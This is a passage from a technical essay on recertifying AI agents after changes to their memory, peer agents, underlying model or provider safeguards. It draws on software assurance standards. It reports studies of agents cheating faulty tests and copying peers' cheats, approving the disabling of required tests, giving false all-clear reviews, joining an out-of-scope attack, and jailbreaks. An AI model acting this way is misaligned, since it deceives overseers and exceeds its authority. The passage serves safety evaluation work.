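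Rules about the meaning of stored text are much weaker. A filter that Nawal and colleagues tested flagged only 39% of the pages that directly helped with a harmful act. Even a filter that caught every such page would let the fire-warden page through. When the filter saw the request and the page together, it stopped 86% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. It stopped only 35% when a neutral request to summarize replaced the harmful request. A rule about individual notes also can't guarantee that a combination of them is safe, as the severance example shows. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents whose memories fill up with misleading information, found that fixed safety instructions in the prompt were not a sufficient defense either.

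Another option is to check the agent's retrieved notes just before it answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the notes. It caught 97% of memory-caused violations in the medical stream and 98% in the registrar's, but by their average scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. When the monitor raises an alarm, the agent could answer without memory, which is less convenient but may be acceptable for a booking service.

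Claims about behavior still need tests with memories that have built up over time. The clinic could build several realistic memories, including a new patient's, a typical one and the fullest that the limits allow, then run the same requests with a frozen copy of each and with no memory. If the fullest contains 4,000 interactions, the results support the claim up to about that size. Past that size, the clinic would have to delete old notes or test again. Even if the agent commits no violations on 40 requests, its true violation rate could still be about 7%, and invented histories may lack the features that make real patients' notes difficult to handle.

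A retest could also come earlier if a memory has drifted unusually far. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on how far models that learn can move from their tested state before they are automatically re-evaluated. For memory, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes converting the stored text and a trusted record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measuring the distance between them. This could reveal gradual distortion, but a small distance is weak evidence of safety because one dangerous note among thousands might hardly change it.

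Finally, the clinic should keep dated copies of each memory. If staff find a harmful note, they can restore a copy from before it appeared, which removes the note and any summaries or skills the agent derived from it inside that memory. This also erases everything useful the agent has learned since that copy was made, and it doesn't remove text the agent has already put into emails or shared files.

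## Changes to peer agents

Another agent may read and act on the emails and shared files that the clinic's agent writes. Suppose the clinic's agent sends orders for repeat prescriptions to an agent at a local pharmacy. Each agent's certification is based on testing that agent alone. The pharmacy can change its agent's prompt, memory or model without telling the clinic, and the clinic's agent will then receive different messages even though nothing at the clinic has changed. The clinic needs to know whether two agents that are safe separately are also safe together, and whether its own agent's certification still holds after the pharmacy replaces its agent.

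### One model, alone and in a team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and, separately, a team of nine agents running on the same model to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them. In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder.

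With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The loss was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview lost the least, 3 points, while the other four models lost 12 to 17. A model's solo results therefore don't predict how it will do in a team, and neither does its loss on a different team task.

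Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and when a coder did notice missed cases, the fault was often outside that coder's part. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The model that labeled these behaviors knew each run's final score, so the scores may have influenced its labels. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Teams performed as well as the single agent on this task when one coder was responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and everyone had a written safety specification.

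### A cheat that spreads between agents

A peer can also change an agent's behavior by showing it a forbidden shortcut. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions before running it. The experiments covered 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though about four fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6-luna.

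Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Software marked a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. These results for GPT-5.6-luna come from several of the experiments.

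| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 | 34% |

The harness caused some of the cheating even without a peer. The team instructions included one sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents with an empty record and no such sentence. But when Vaid changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1.

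Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent saw its six neighbors' latest code, unlabeled, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Every task in the study was a programming problem that an honest agent was bound to fail, so the rates can't be applied to an agent that books appointments.

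A certifier who tested the agent alone would have measured the 7% correctly but missed the 94%, even though the model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

### Which models resist their peers

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It did less well in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, where Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had a teammate ask the model to approve switching off a required test. Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four, eight or sixteen backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates, it approved in only 8%, so the higher approval rates came from teammates' support for the request, not from the size of the team. GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models never approved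 the request.

The ranking of models can also reverse between studies. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to cheat and found that agents built on them could lead stronger commercial models to cheat. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study. A model's resistance to one kind of peer influence is weak evidence that it will resist another.

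Adding peers also gives a reviewing agent more work to check. Wu and colleagues asked models to review teammates' test logs, one of which was missing entries that would have revealed a forbidden edit. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear with one or four teammates, but with sixteen they did so in 74% of runs, making a claim about every log after opening only some. An agent certified as a reviewer for a team of four would need new tests before it reviewed sixteen.

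Agents have also joined their peers in serious misconduct outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognized that the attack was out of scope. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, attributed the agents' participation partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

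### When a partner is replaced

Replacing an agent that cheated does not remove the work it left behind. Wu and colleagues had five leading models take over coding sessions in which a weaker model had cheated. The new models failed 56 of 165 takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat. In many cases the new model flagged the cheat as wrong but left it in.

Replacing an agent with a more capable one can also disrupt a team that had adapted to the old agent. In *TeamTR* (2026), researchers replaced the smallest of three models that had trained together with a newer, larger one, and the team's score on a mathematics test immediately dropped by 18%. Adapting the new model to the team beforehand largely prevented the drop. The experiment measured skill, not safety, and the method's mathematical guarantee excludes the replacement step. The order in which agents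 speak may also matter. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports large swings in outcomes when agents with unchanged instructions spoke in a different order.

So a new partner agent requires some check. Testing every pair would take a lot of work, since ten clinics' agents and ten pharmacies' agents make 100 pairs. Software engineers have a method that would need only 20 checks, one for each agent.

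### Assume–guarantee reasoning

The method, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated for programs that run together, gives each component a conditional promise. The pharmacy's agent might promise *P*, "I release medicine only against a doctor's prescription", on the assumption *A* that every order it receives carries the number of a prescription that a doctor has signed. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, write this as ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*P*⟩, which means that any system containing *M*₁ and satisfying *A* also satisfies *P*. The simplest rule for two components is

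$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\,\langle P\rangle \qquad\quad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\,\langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\,\langle P\rangle}$$

The first premise is the pharmacy agent's conditional guarantee. The second is that the clinic's agent, *M*₂, sends only orders with valid numbers, whatever it is connected to ("true" means there is no assumption). When the two agents work together, the second premise ensures that *A* holds, and the first then ensures that *P* holds. In a longer chain, each component's guarantee has to satisfy the next component's assumption.

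If the clinic replaces its agent, somebody only has to check that the new one keeps promise *A*. The evidence about the pharmacy's agent still applies. Modular certification in aviation relies on the same reasoning. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu also describe a "weakest assumption", which a partner satisfies if and only if *P* holds with that partner. A promise that assumes less can hold with more partners. The clinic's restricted database account requires no assumption about the pharmacy, because no message can widen the account's access.

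### Adding up the errors

An agent built on a language model meets its guarantees only with some probability. Suppose five agents work in a chain, and each fails to meet its guarantee 1% of the time when the previous agent has met its own. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. This rule, called the union bound, holds whether or not the failures are independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses such a bound for three layers of protection around one agent. According to the paper, the structure of the argument still holds after the model is replaced, but the probabilities need to be measured again. The paper leaves groups of agents for future work.

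Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, offers certificates for a different question, namely how much replacing one part can change what comes out at the end. The certificate first sorts messages into classes that count as equivalent, such as all ways of ordering the same medicine for the same patient. The defect of a link is the largest difference in its output between two equivalent inputs. For any final event *E* that the certificate covers, such as a wrong delivery,

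$$\left|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{old}}(E)-\Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}(E)\right|\ \le\ \min\{1,\ \epsilon_0+\eta_1+\dots+\eta_n\}$$

Here ε₀ is the difference in the chain's input, and each η is an upper bound on one link's defect. If five agents each have an η of 1% and the input is the same, the probability of a wrong delivery can change by at most 5 percentage points, so a probability of 0.5% could rise to as much as 5.5%.

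The union bound is needed because the defects are estimated from tests. If each of the five estimates has a 1% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5%. The clinic could then be 95% confident that the change is no more than 5 points. The 5% limits the chance of an estimation error and is separate from the 5-point limit on the change. Neither figure shows that the old chain was safe, so a new chain that closely matches a dangerous one will still get a good certificate.

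Getting to 1% also takes many runs. Priami's formula requires about 134,000 runs of each message to estimate the difference between just two messages to within 1 point, with two possible outcomes and 99% confidence. Even that many runs would not establish the defect, because the defect is the worst case over all equivalent messages, including those nobody tried. Priami checked the mathematics on six small sorting programs and has not yet applied it to a language model.

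### Why the argument breaks down for agents

Conventional programs exchange data of fixed types, so software can reject an order with no prescription number, but it can't reliably reject a message that misleads or applies pressure. The sentence about acceptance in Vaid's experiments was true and looked harmless, yet it made cheating far more common. Priami's certificates can be joined only if neighboring links sort messages into the same classes, and it is hard to say which classes would have distinguished that sentence from harmless messages.

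Agents also influence each other. The clinic's agent sends an order, the pharmacy's agent replies, and the reply affects the next order. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu's rule does not allow circular reasoning, in which each agent keeps its promise only because the other does. Other rules allow it by going one step at a time. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) requires both components to start correctly, and requires each one's correct behavior so far to guarantee the conditions that the other needs for its next step. This works well for promises that always hold, but if every step has a 1% defect, the errors add up. If five agents pass their work around 20 times, they take 100 steps, and the bound reaches 100%, which rules out nothing.

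In simulations with nine language models, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that groups of individually well-behaved agents could settle into stable misaligned states because they tended to follow the majority. Agents with memory are also harder to handle with Priami's method, because it requires the whole relevant history to count as part of the configuration.

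Different agents also tend to fail together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) shows that this can help or hurt, depending on how the agents are arranged. The effect is easy to calculate for five agents that each fail 1% of the time.

| Arrangement | Failures independent | All fail on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| A chain that fails if any agent fails | 4.9% | 1% |
| Five checkers that fail only if all of them miss the problem | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

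The union bound for a chain still holds when agents share failures, but shared failures can make extra checkers almost useless. Beaumaster and Schrater measured this with copies of a model that had to infer something about a teammate. Moving from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5 cut a single copy's error rate from 32% to 11%, but the chance that three copies were all wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If errors were independent, that chance would have been 0.15% for Claude Opus 5.5.

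Using different models only partly prevents shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong, far more than the correlation between pairs of models would predict. If the pharmacy switches to the model that the clinic already uses, each agent may still pass its own tests while the two get worse at catching each other's mistakes.

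### Limits on messages

Restricting how agents communicate can recover some of the argument. The clinic and pharmacy could replace free text with a form containing a patient number, a medicine code, a quantity and a prescription number. *Concordat* (2026) enforces such a protocol by changing the model's options on each turn. Ordinary software at the pharmacy could then look up every prescription in the doctors' records before its agent sees the order. Assumption *A* would hold for any partner, and the clinic could replace its agent without affecting that claim. A "notes" field on the form would bring back the problem, unless only people read it.

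Loops are easier to handle if agents have a fixed number of exchanges and start each task with a fresh context. Some evidence supports using a fresh context. When Vaid gave agents a new problem in the same conversation, the share that cheated again was 70% among those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

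Teams that share their work can also hold back each submission until it passes tests that the agents can't see. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might be better still, since agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, but nobody has tested this in Vaid's setting. Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked as accepted.

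Strict limits can make agents much less useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two open-weight models in which software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they kept trying other unsafe routes. None of the seven enforcement and verification systems the paper compares had been fully evaluated on groups of agents.

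A form can't support claims that depend on how the agents use each other's judgment, such as "the two agents together notice a dangerous combination of medicines". To support those claims, the clinic and pharmacy would have to test the agents together, and test them again when either side replaces its agent. They would also have to agree to tell each other about such changes, because the clinic can't see the pharmacy's configuration.

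## Updates to the underlying model and its safeguards

The clinic also can't see what happens inside the company that supplies its agent's language model. Even if the clinic leaves its prompts, tools and memory rules exactly as certified, the provider may replace the model or a filter that screens its inputs and outputs.

Evidence about limits outside the model, such as the restricted database account, still holds after the model is replaced. But the leak rate, the refusal rate and everything else the testers learned from the agent's replies are findings about the old model. Keeping the same harness doesn't make the new model's behavior predictable either, since the same harness can affect successive GPT versions very differently.

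### Pinned versions, aliases and retirement dates

A program that uses a hosted model names the model in every request. A pinned name always refers to the same weights, but the provider can point an alias at a newer version. In 2025, Anthropic told developers that its aliases typically moved within a week of a new release, and recommended pinned names for products in use.

Pinned model names and aliases are easy to confuse. Anthropic's older pinned names end in a date, and the same name without the date is an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company changed its naming with the Claude 4.6 generation, so names such as "claude-opus-4-6" are pinned even though they have no date.

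Pinning a model version only postpones the change, because providers retire old models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company does this to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI also retires models regularly, but gives longer notice for most of them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 60 days | 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialized variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews |
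| Recent example | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on September 30, 2026, retirement on November 30 | GPT-5: notice on June 11, 2026, shutdown on December 11 |
| After that date | Requests fail | Standard requests fail, but some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity |

OpenAI can give less notice if safety or legal compliance requires it. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so the same model can become unavailable on different days depending on where the clinic bought access.

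Sixty days includes a little over 40 working days. If a full evaluation takes 20 of them, the clinic could test the replacement, fix any problems and test once more, provided it starts on the day of the notice. The recommended replacement may change during that time. In June 2026, a table quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, listed GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. By November, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that had spent the summer validating GPT-5.5 could still use it, but would probably have to switch models again sooner than if it had moved to GPT-6.1 Sol.

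Customers can't rerun their tests on a model after it is shut down, so the clinic has to compare the two versions before then. It should save the old model's full replies as well as the scores, in case it later needs to score both versions by a new method. Teams that kept their tests in OpenAI's hosted evaluation service had to move those too, because OpenAI set the service to close on November 30, 2026.

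A clinic could avoid the forced retirement of its model by running one with downloadable weights on its own computers, but it would then have to find and install safety fixes itself.

### Changes under a fixed name

Pinning a model's name fixes its weights but not everything else the provider runs. Anthropic says its request router, safety classifiers and token sampling method can change under the same name, occasionally causing minor differences in behavior. If the clinic's safety case relies on the provider's classifier to stop dangerous requests, part of its evidence is about a component whose version the clinic can't pin. A safeguard can also stay switched on after a software update but stop receiving the data it was built to check. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents this kind of fault in widely used AI software.

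Providers can also remove settings. Testers often lower a model's "temperature", which controls how random its token choices are, to make results easier to repeat. Anthropic's newer models accept only the default value, and the October 2026 version of its interface removed the setting for every model. A clinic that certified its agent at a low temperature can't reproduce that configuration on a current Claude model.

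### Measured drift between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early measurement, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. These models are now of historical interest, but the pattern of changes is still instructive.

| Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly sorted numbers into prime and composite | 84% → 51% | 50% → 76% |
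| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Answered them when a jailbreak was added | 78% → 31% | 100% → 96% |
| Wrote code that worked as delivered | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Wrote code that worked once extra text was removed | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% |

On sensitive questions asked without a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), GPT-4 became more cautious over the same three months in which GPT-3.5 became less cautious. A provider's claim of "improved safety" is therefore weak evidence about any one model.

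GPT-4 got worse at identifying prime numbers mostly because the June version, unlike the March version, didn't work through the steps when asked to. Its answers averaged about 4 characters, down from 638, and it called almost every number composite. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the two versions' accuracy was much closer, at 60% in March and 51% in June.

A better model can still break a working system. In the coding tests, GPT-4's June code was more often correct, but the model had started to put formatting marks around it, so the testing software couldn't run it. The clinic's outgoing filter could fail in a similar way if a new model wrote record numbers with spaces between the digits.

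Chen and colleagues compared dated versions that developers could choose between, whereas *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a large change in GPT-5's behavior under the same model name. The paper tested how chatbots respond to a simulated user with delusional beliefs, and compared its October 2025 results with those another benchmark had published in August. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and escalation, as helpful behavior, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. Different teams ran the two rounds, which might explain some of the difference, but GPT-4o's results stayed about the same. The comparison covers only 14 opening prompts.

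The same researchers found that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the developer API. A safety result from the app is therefore poor evidence about an agent that calls the model directly.

### Telling real drift from noise

Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that most drift studies can't distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose a model gives 4 bad answers out of 1,000 before an update and 9 out of 1,000 after it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

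Kaplan's remedy is to calibrate the test. The tester first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then measures models altered by known amounts to learn how small a change the test can detect. If a later comparison finds no difference, the tester reports how large a change the test could have missed.

Kaplan created known amounts of drift by training two small open-weight models on medical advice and varying how much of it was subtly harmful. Llama 3.1, which answers without reasoning first, shifted steadily toward misaligned answers as the harmful share grew. Qwen3.5-9B normally reasons before answering, and its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. The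 training had therefore changed the model even at lower harmful shares, but reasoning had kept most of the change out of its answers.

Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. If the clinic tests a new model with reasoning on and somebody later turns it off, the agent may behave in ways the tests didn't reveal. The clinic should record the reasoning setting as part of the configuration and test with reasoning both on and off if the setting might change. Kaplan deliberately damaged two small models, so the experiment shows that reasoning can hide drift but not how often it does so after a provider's update.

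Chat tests are weak evidence of how an agent acts, and they can also miss drift. Kaplan describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that learned to cheat during training and became more broadly misaligned. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

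In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company released the new version because of the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

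OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together probably weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the new model on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users therefore had three different configurations in less than a week, and any test run that weekend measured one that was no longer in use by Tuesday.

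If the clinic claimed that its agent doesn't simply agree with patients about their own diagnosis, OpenAI's approval of the update did not support that claim, even if OpenAI's tests were accurate about everything they measured. The clinic would have needed its own test. But OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so customers had no particular reason to run their own tests that week.

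### Newer versions are not reliably safer

Recertifiers can't assume that each new model is at least as safe as the last. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, ran a security test on 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that OpenAI's models did not get safer with every release. GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 1 of 10 runs and its successor, GPT-5.1, in all 10, while several later versions did better. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. Leong couldn't tell whether it came from the models' training or from how the provider ran them. A single test also isn't enough to rank the models' safety in general.

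A new model may also pass an old test for the wrong reason. In one case that Leong describes, a tool returned a message that the task was complete, so the model stopped before the point where it would have acted unsafely. The run looked the same as a safe one. Before the clinic accepts a perfect score from a new model, somebody should read a sample of the runs and check that the agent had a chance to fail.

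### Suspending an agent until it passes again

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a strict rule for agents at financial institutions. Software checks the model version with the provider every hour for the riskiest tier of agents, every day for the middle tier and every week for the lowest. If the version has changed, the institution immediately suspends the agent and retests it, and the agent resumes work only if it passes. Nobody can waive this for the top two tiers.

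The institution also discards its record of how the agent normally reasons. That record is an average over many test runs, and software measures how far the agent's recent reasoning has moved from it, much as in the proposed check for drifting memory. A new model may phrase its reasoning differently, so comparing it with the old average could cause false alarms or false reassurance. Building a new record takes at least 500 runs for the riskiest agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest, and people must review at least a tenth of the runs.

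Narayanan and Nagaraj tested parts of their system in a simulation of 17 agents, using artificial data in place of a model's reasoning. They did not simulate a version change, so the case for suspension is based on argument rather than test results.

Their rule would protect the clinic from an update like the one to GPT-4o, as long as the clinic's tests covered sycophancy. But patients couldn't use the booking service while the tests ran, which could take weeks. If all of the clinic's agents used the same model, a new release would make all of them unavailable during testing.

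Pinning avoids most of this disruption, because the old version can keep working while the clinic tests the new one. The clinic then needs to suspend the agent only if a change arrives before the tests are finished, for example because an alias moved or the provider withdrew a model early. Hourly checks would still leave an agent running on an untested model for up to an hour, and weekly checks for up to a week.

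Keeping the old version is also risky, because its certificate is based on the attacks that testers knew about at the time, and fixes that require retraining arrive only in a new version. In the 2023 tests, the jailbreak worked on 78% of sensitive questions with the March version of GPT-4 and 31% with the June version. If outsiders had tried it 100 times a month, about 47 more attempts would have succeeded for each month of delay in updating.

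If the old model has no known serious flaw, I think the clinic should keep it until the new one has passed, since the new one could be worse. If the new one fixes a known serious flaw, waiting is harder to defend. The clinic could then switch early but limit the agent to tasks that software outside the model can make safe, such as listing available appointments without opening any records.

A provider can introduce a new classifier or router without changing the version number. To detect such changes, the clinic could send the agent the same set of requests every day and compare its replies, after measuring how much they vary when nothing has changed. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 27% of the answers differed between the March and June versions, compared with 3% to 7% when the same version took the survey twice.

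## Change-impact analysis in safety-critical software

Daily checks can show that something has changed, but not which safety claims the change affects. Engineers who write software for aircraft, cars and industrial machinery have used change-impact analysis to deal with this problem for decades. Before they release a change, they trace what it could affect, check those parts again and keep the old evidence for the rest. The US aviation regulator described the analysis for its certification staff in an order on airborne software (FAA, 2011). The FAA has since replaced the order, but its *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) gives a shorter version.

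### From a change to a list of tests

Engineers first record the approved version and exactly what will change, including code, compilers, hardware and settings. They then follow traceability links from the changed item to find what else it might affect. These links, made during development, connect each requirement to the part of the design that meets it, that part to its code, and the code to its tests. Engineers also look for components that exchange data, call each other, or compete for memory and processor time.

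Suppose the clinic has ordinary booking software, with no language model in it.

| Component | Uses | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Date parser | Nothing else | T1: reads dates correctly |
| Slot finder | Date parser | T2: lists only free slots |
| Booking writer | Slot finder | T3: never books a slot twice |
| Reminder sender | Date parser | T4: writes to the right patient |
| Account check | Nothing else | T5: rejects wrong passwords |
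| Record viewer | Account check | T6: opens only the logged-in patient's record |

If each arrow runs from a component to one that uses it, the dependency graph is

$$\text{parser}\to\text{slot finder}\to\text{booking writer},\qquad \text{parser}\to\text{reminder sender},\qquad \text{account check}\to\text{record viewer}$$

The affected set contains the changed components and every component reachable from them along the arrows. If an engineer changes how the parser reads "3/4", the set starts with the parser. Following the arrows one step adds the slot finder and the reminder sender, and a second step adds the booking writer. No arrow leads any further, so the engineer considers T1 to T4 for retesting and keeps the results of T5 and T6.

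The set contains everything the change could affect, which may be much more than it does affect. For older aircraft systems, the FAA order treated changed components more strictly than unchanged components affected by the change. Engineers might not have to recheck how thoroughly the tests exercised the internal code of an affected but unchanged component, but they still had to test its connections and the affected functions.

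The regulator examines a change more closely when the possible harm is more severe. Under the order, a change was major if it could make the aircraft less safe. Warning signs included new functions, changes to the information pilots use for decisions, and spare memory falling below 5%. Engineers could not call a change minor just because it altered few lines of code, since one extra zero can turn a limit of 10 into 100. But they could treat a new setting as minor if it stayed within a range they had already tested.

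Finally, the engineers run the chosen tests, write any that are missing, and update the safety case. At the clinic, the claim that nobody books a slot twice would need a new result from T3, while the claim about patient records would keep its old one.

### When skipping a test is safe

Engineers can also choose tests based on what each one did when it last ran. Parasoft sells testing software that records which files each test touched and, when a file changes, selects the tests that touched it.

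A selection method is called safe if it never leaves out an existing test that would reveal a fault in the new version. The computer scientists Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold worked out conditions for this in the 1990s. Let *P* be the old program, *P′* the new one and *T* the set of tests. Under two conditions,

$$\{t\in T: P'(t)\text{ is wrong}\}\subseteq\{t\in T: P'(t)\neq P(t)\}\subseteq\{t\in T: t\text{ runs changed or deleted code}\}$$

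The first step holds if the old program passed every test and the right answers haven't changed, because any wrong answer must then differ from the old one. The second holds if only the code has changed and the program always gives the same output for the same input. A test that executes no changed code then behaves exactly as it did before. Under these conditions, engineers who rerun every test that executes changed code will find every fault the full set would have found.

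The guarantee doesn't cover faults that no existing test can find. Suppose T4 gives the reminder sender a ready-made date and never runs the parser. Skipping T4 is safe because it would pass even if the parser were broken. But real reminders use the parser, and the affected set shows that nobody has tested the connection between the parser and the reminder sender. The clinic needs a new test, because selection methods only choose among existing ones.

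### Partitioning

The clinic kept T6 because no arrow leads from the date parser to the record viewer. But if the two share memory, a bug in the parser could overwrite the viewer's data even though neither uses the other. Partitioning is meant to prevent such hidden connections.

On an aircraft computer that runs several applications, the operating system gives each one a fixed area of memory and fixed slots of processor time, so one application cannot corrupt or delay another. Engineers can therefore replace the maintenance software without retesting a flight-control program on the same processor, as long as any messages between the two stay within the agreed format, range and rate.

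All the evidence they keep now depends on the partition, so they have to verify the partitioning software as strictly as the most critical application it protects. The order also told engineers to check that each change left the protection intact.

### What the standards ask for

Several standards require this kind of analysis, although they divide up the work differently.

DO-178C, an industry standard that aviation regulators accept as a way to get airborne software approved, requires engineers to verify both what they changed and what the change affects. It has five software levels, based on how much harm a failure could do, and higher levels require more thorough checks. For whole aircraft systems, Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes a newer standard under which engineers label every element as new, modified, affected, or unmodified and unaffected, and do different work for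 each label.

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. It requires engineers to analyze the effect of a software modification before making it, then return to the appropriate stage of development and work forward from there. ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, requires carmakers to assess how each requested change would affect safety before deciding whether to accept it.

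Standards also change while old products stay in service. The European aviation regulator EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* includes rules for modifying software approved under earlier versions of DO-178. Changing even a small part of an agent certified against last year's safety tests raises the same question of whether to apply the old standard or the new one.

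### Approving a component for reuse

A supplier may sell the same operating system or sensor to many manufacturers and want to avoid producing all the evidence again for each one. The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-148 lets the developer of a reusable software component get credit for part of the approval work in advance. The developer must state the component's limits and the assumptions behind its evidence. The company that installs the component must respect those limits and complete the remaining checks on the actual aircraft.

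ISO 26262 has a similar idea, the "safety element out of context", which uses assume–guarantee reasoning with people checking the assumptions. For example, the supplier of a brake sensor might assume that the car's computer will notice within 50 milliseconds if the sensor stops sending data. A carmaker that buys the sensor must check this assumption. If its computer takes 200 milliseconds, the carmaker must change the car or the sensor, or show that the difference is harmless.

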